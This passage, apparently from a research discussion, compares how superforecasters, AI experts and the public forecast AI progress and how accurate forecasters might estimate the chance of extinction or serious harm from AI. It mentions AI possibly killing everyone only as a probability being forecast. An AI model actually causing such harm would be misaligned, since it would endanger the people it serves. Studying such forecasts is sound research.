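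Some evidence suggests that skill at forecasting doesn't replace knowledge of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Someone who underestimates what AI will be able to do may also underestimate the chance of extinction, so the superforecasters' low figure from 2022 isn't necessarily the most reliable. However, predicting how fast AI will improve is a different task from predicting whether it will kill everyone.

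Murphy and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of forecasting skill. They compared members of the public whose forecasts in other studies had been accurate with members whose forecasts had been poor. Neither group consistently expected faster AI progress. So among the public, forecasting skill alone does not seem to produce the superforecasters' higher expectations of AI. The comparison used questions from the first three waves. Repeating it with the Wave 9 answers would show whether accurate forecasters among the public also give serious harm a probability closer to 70% than to 35%.
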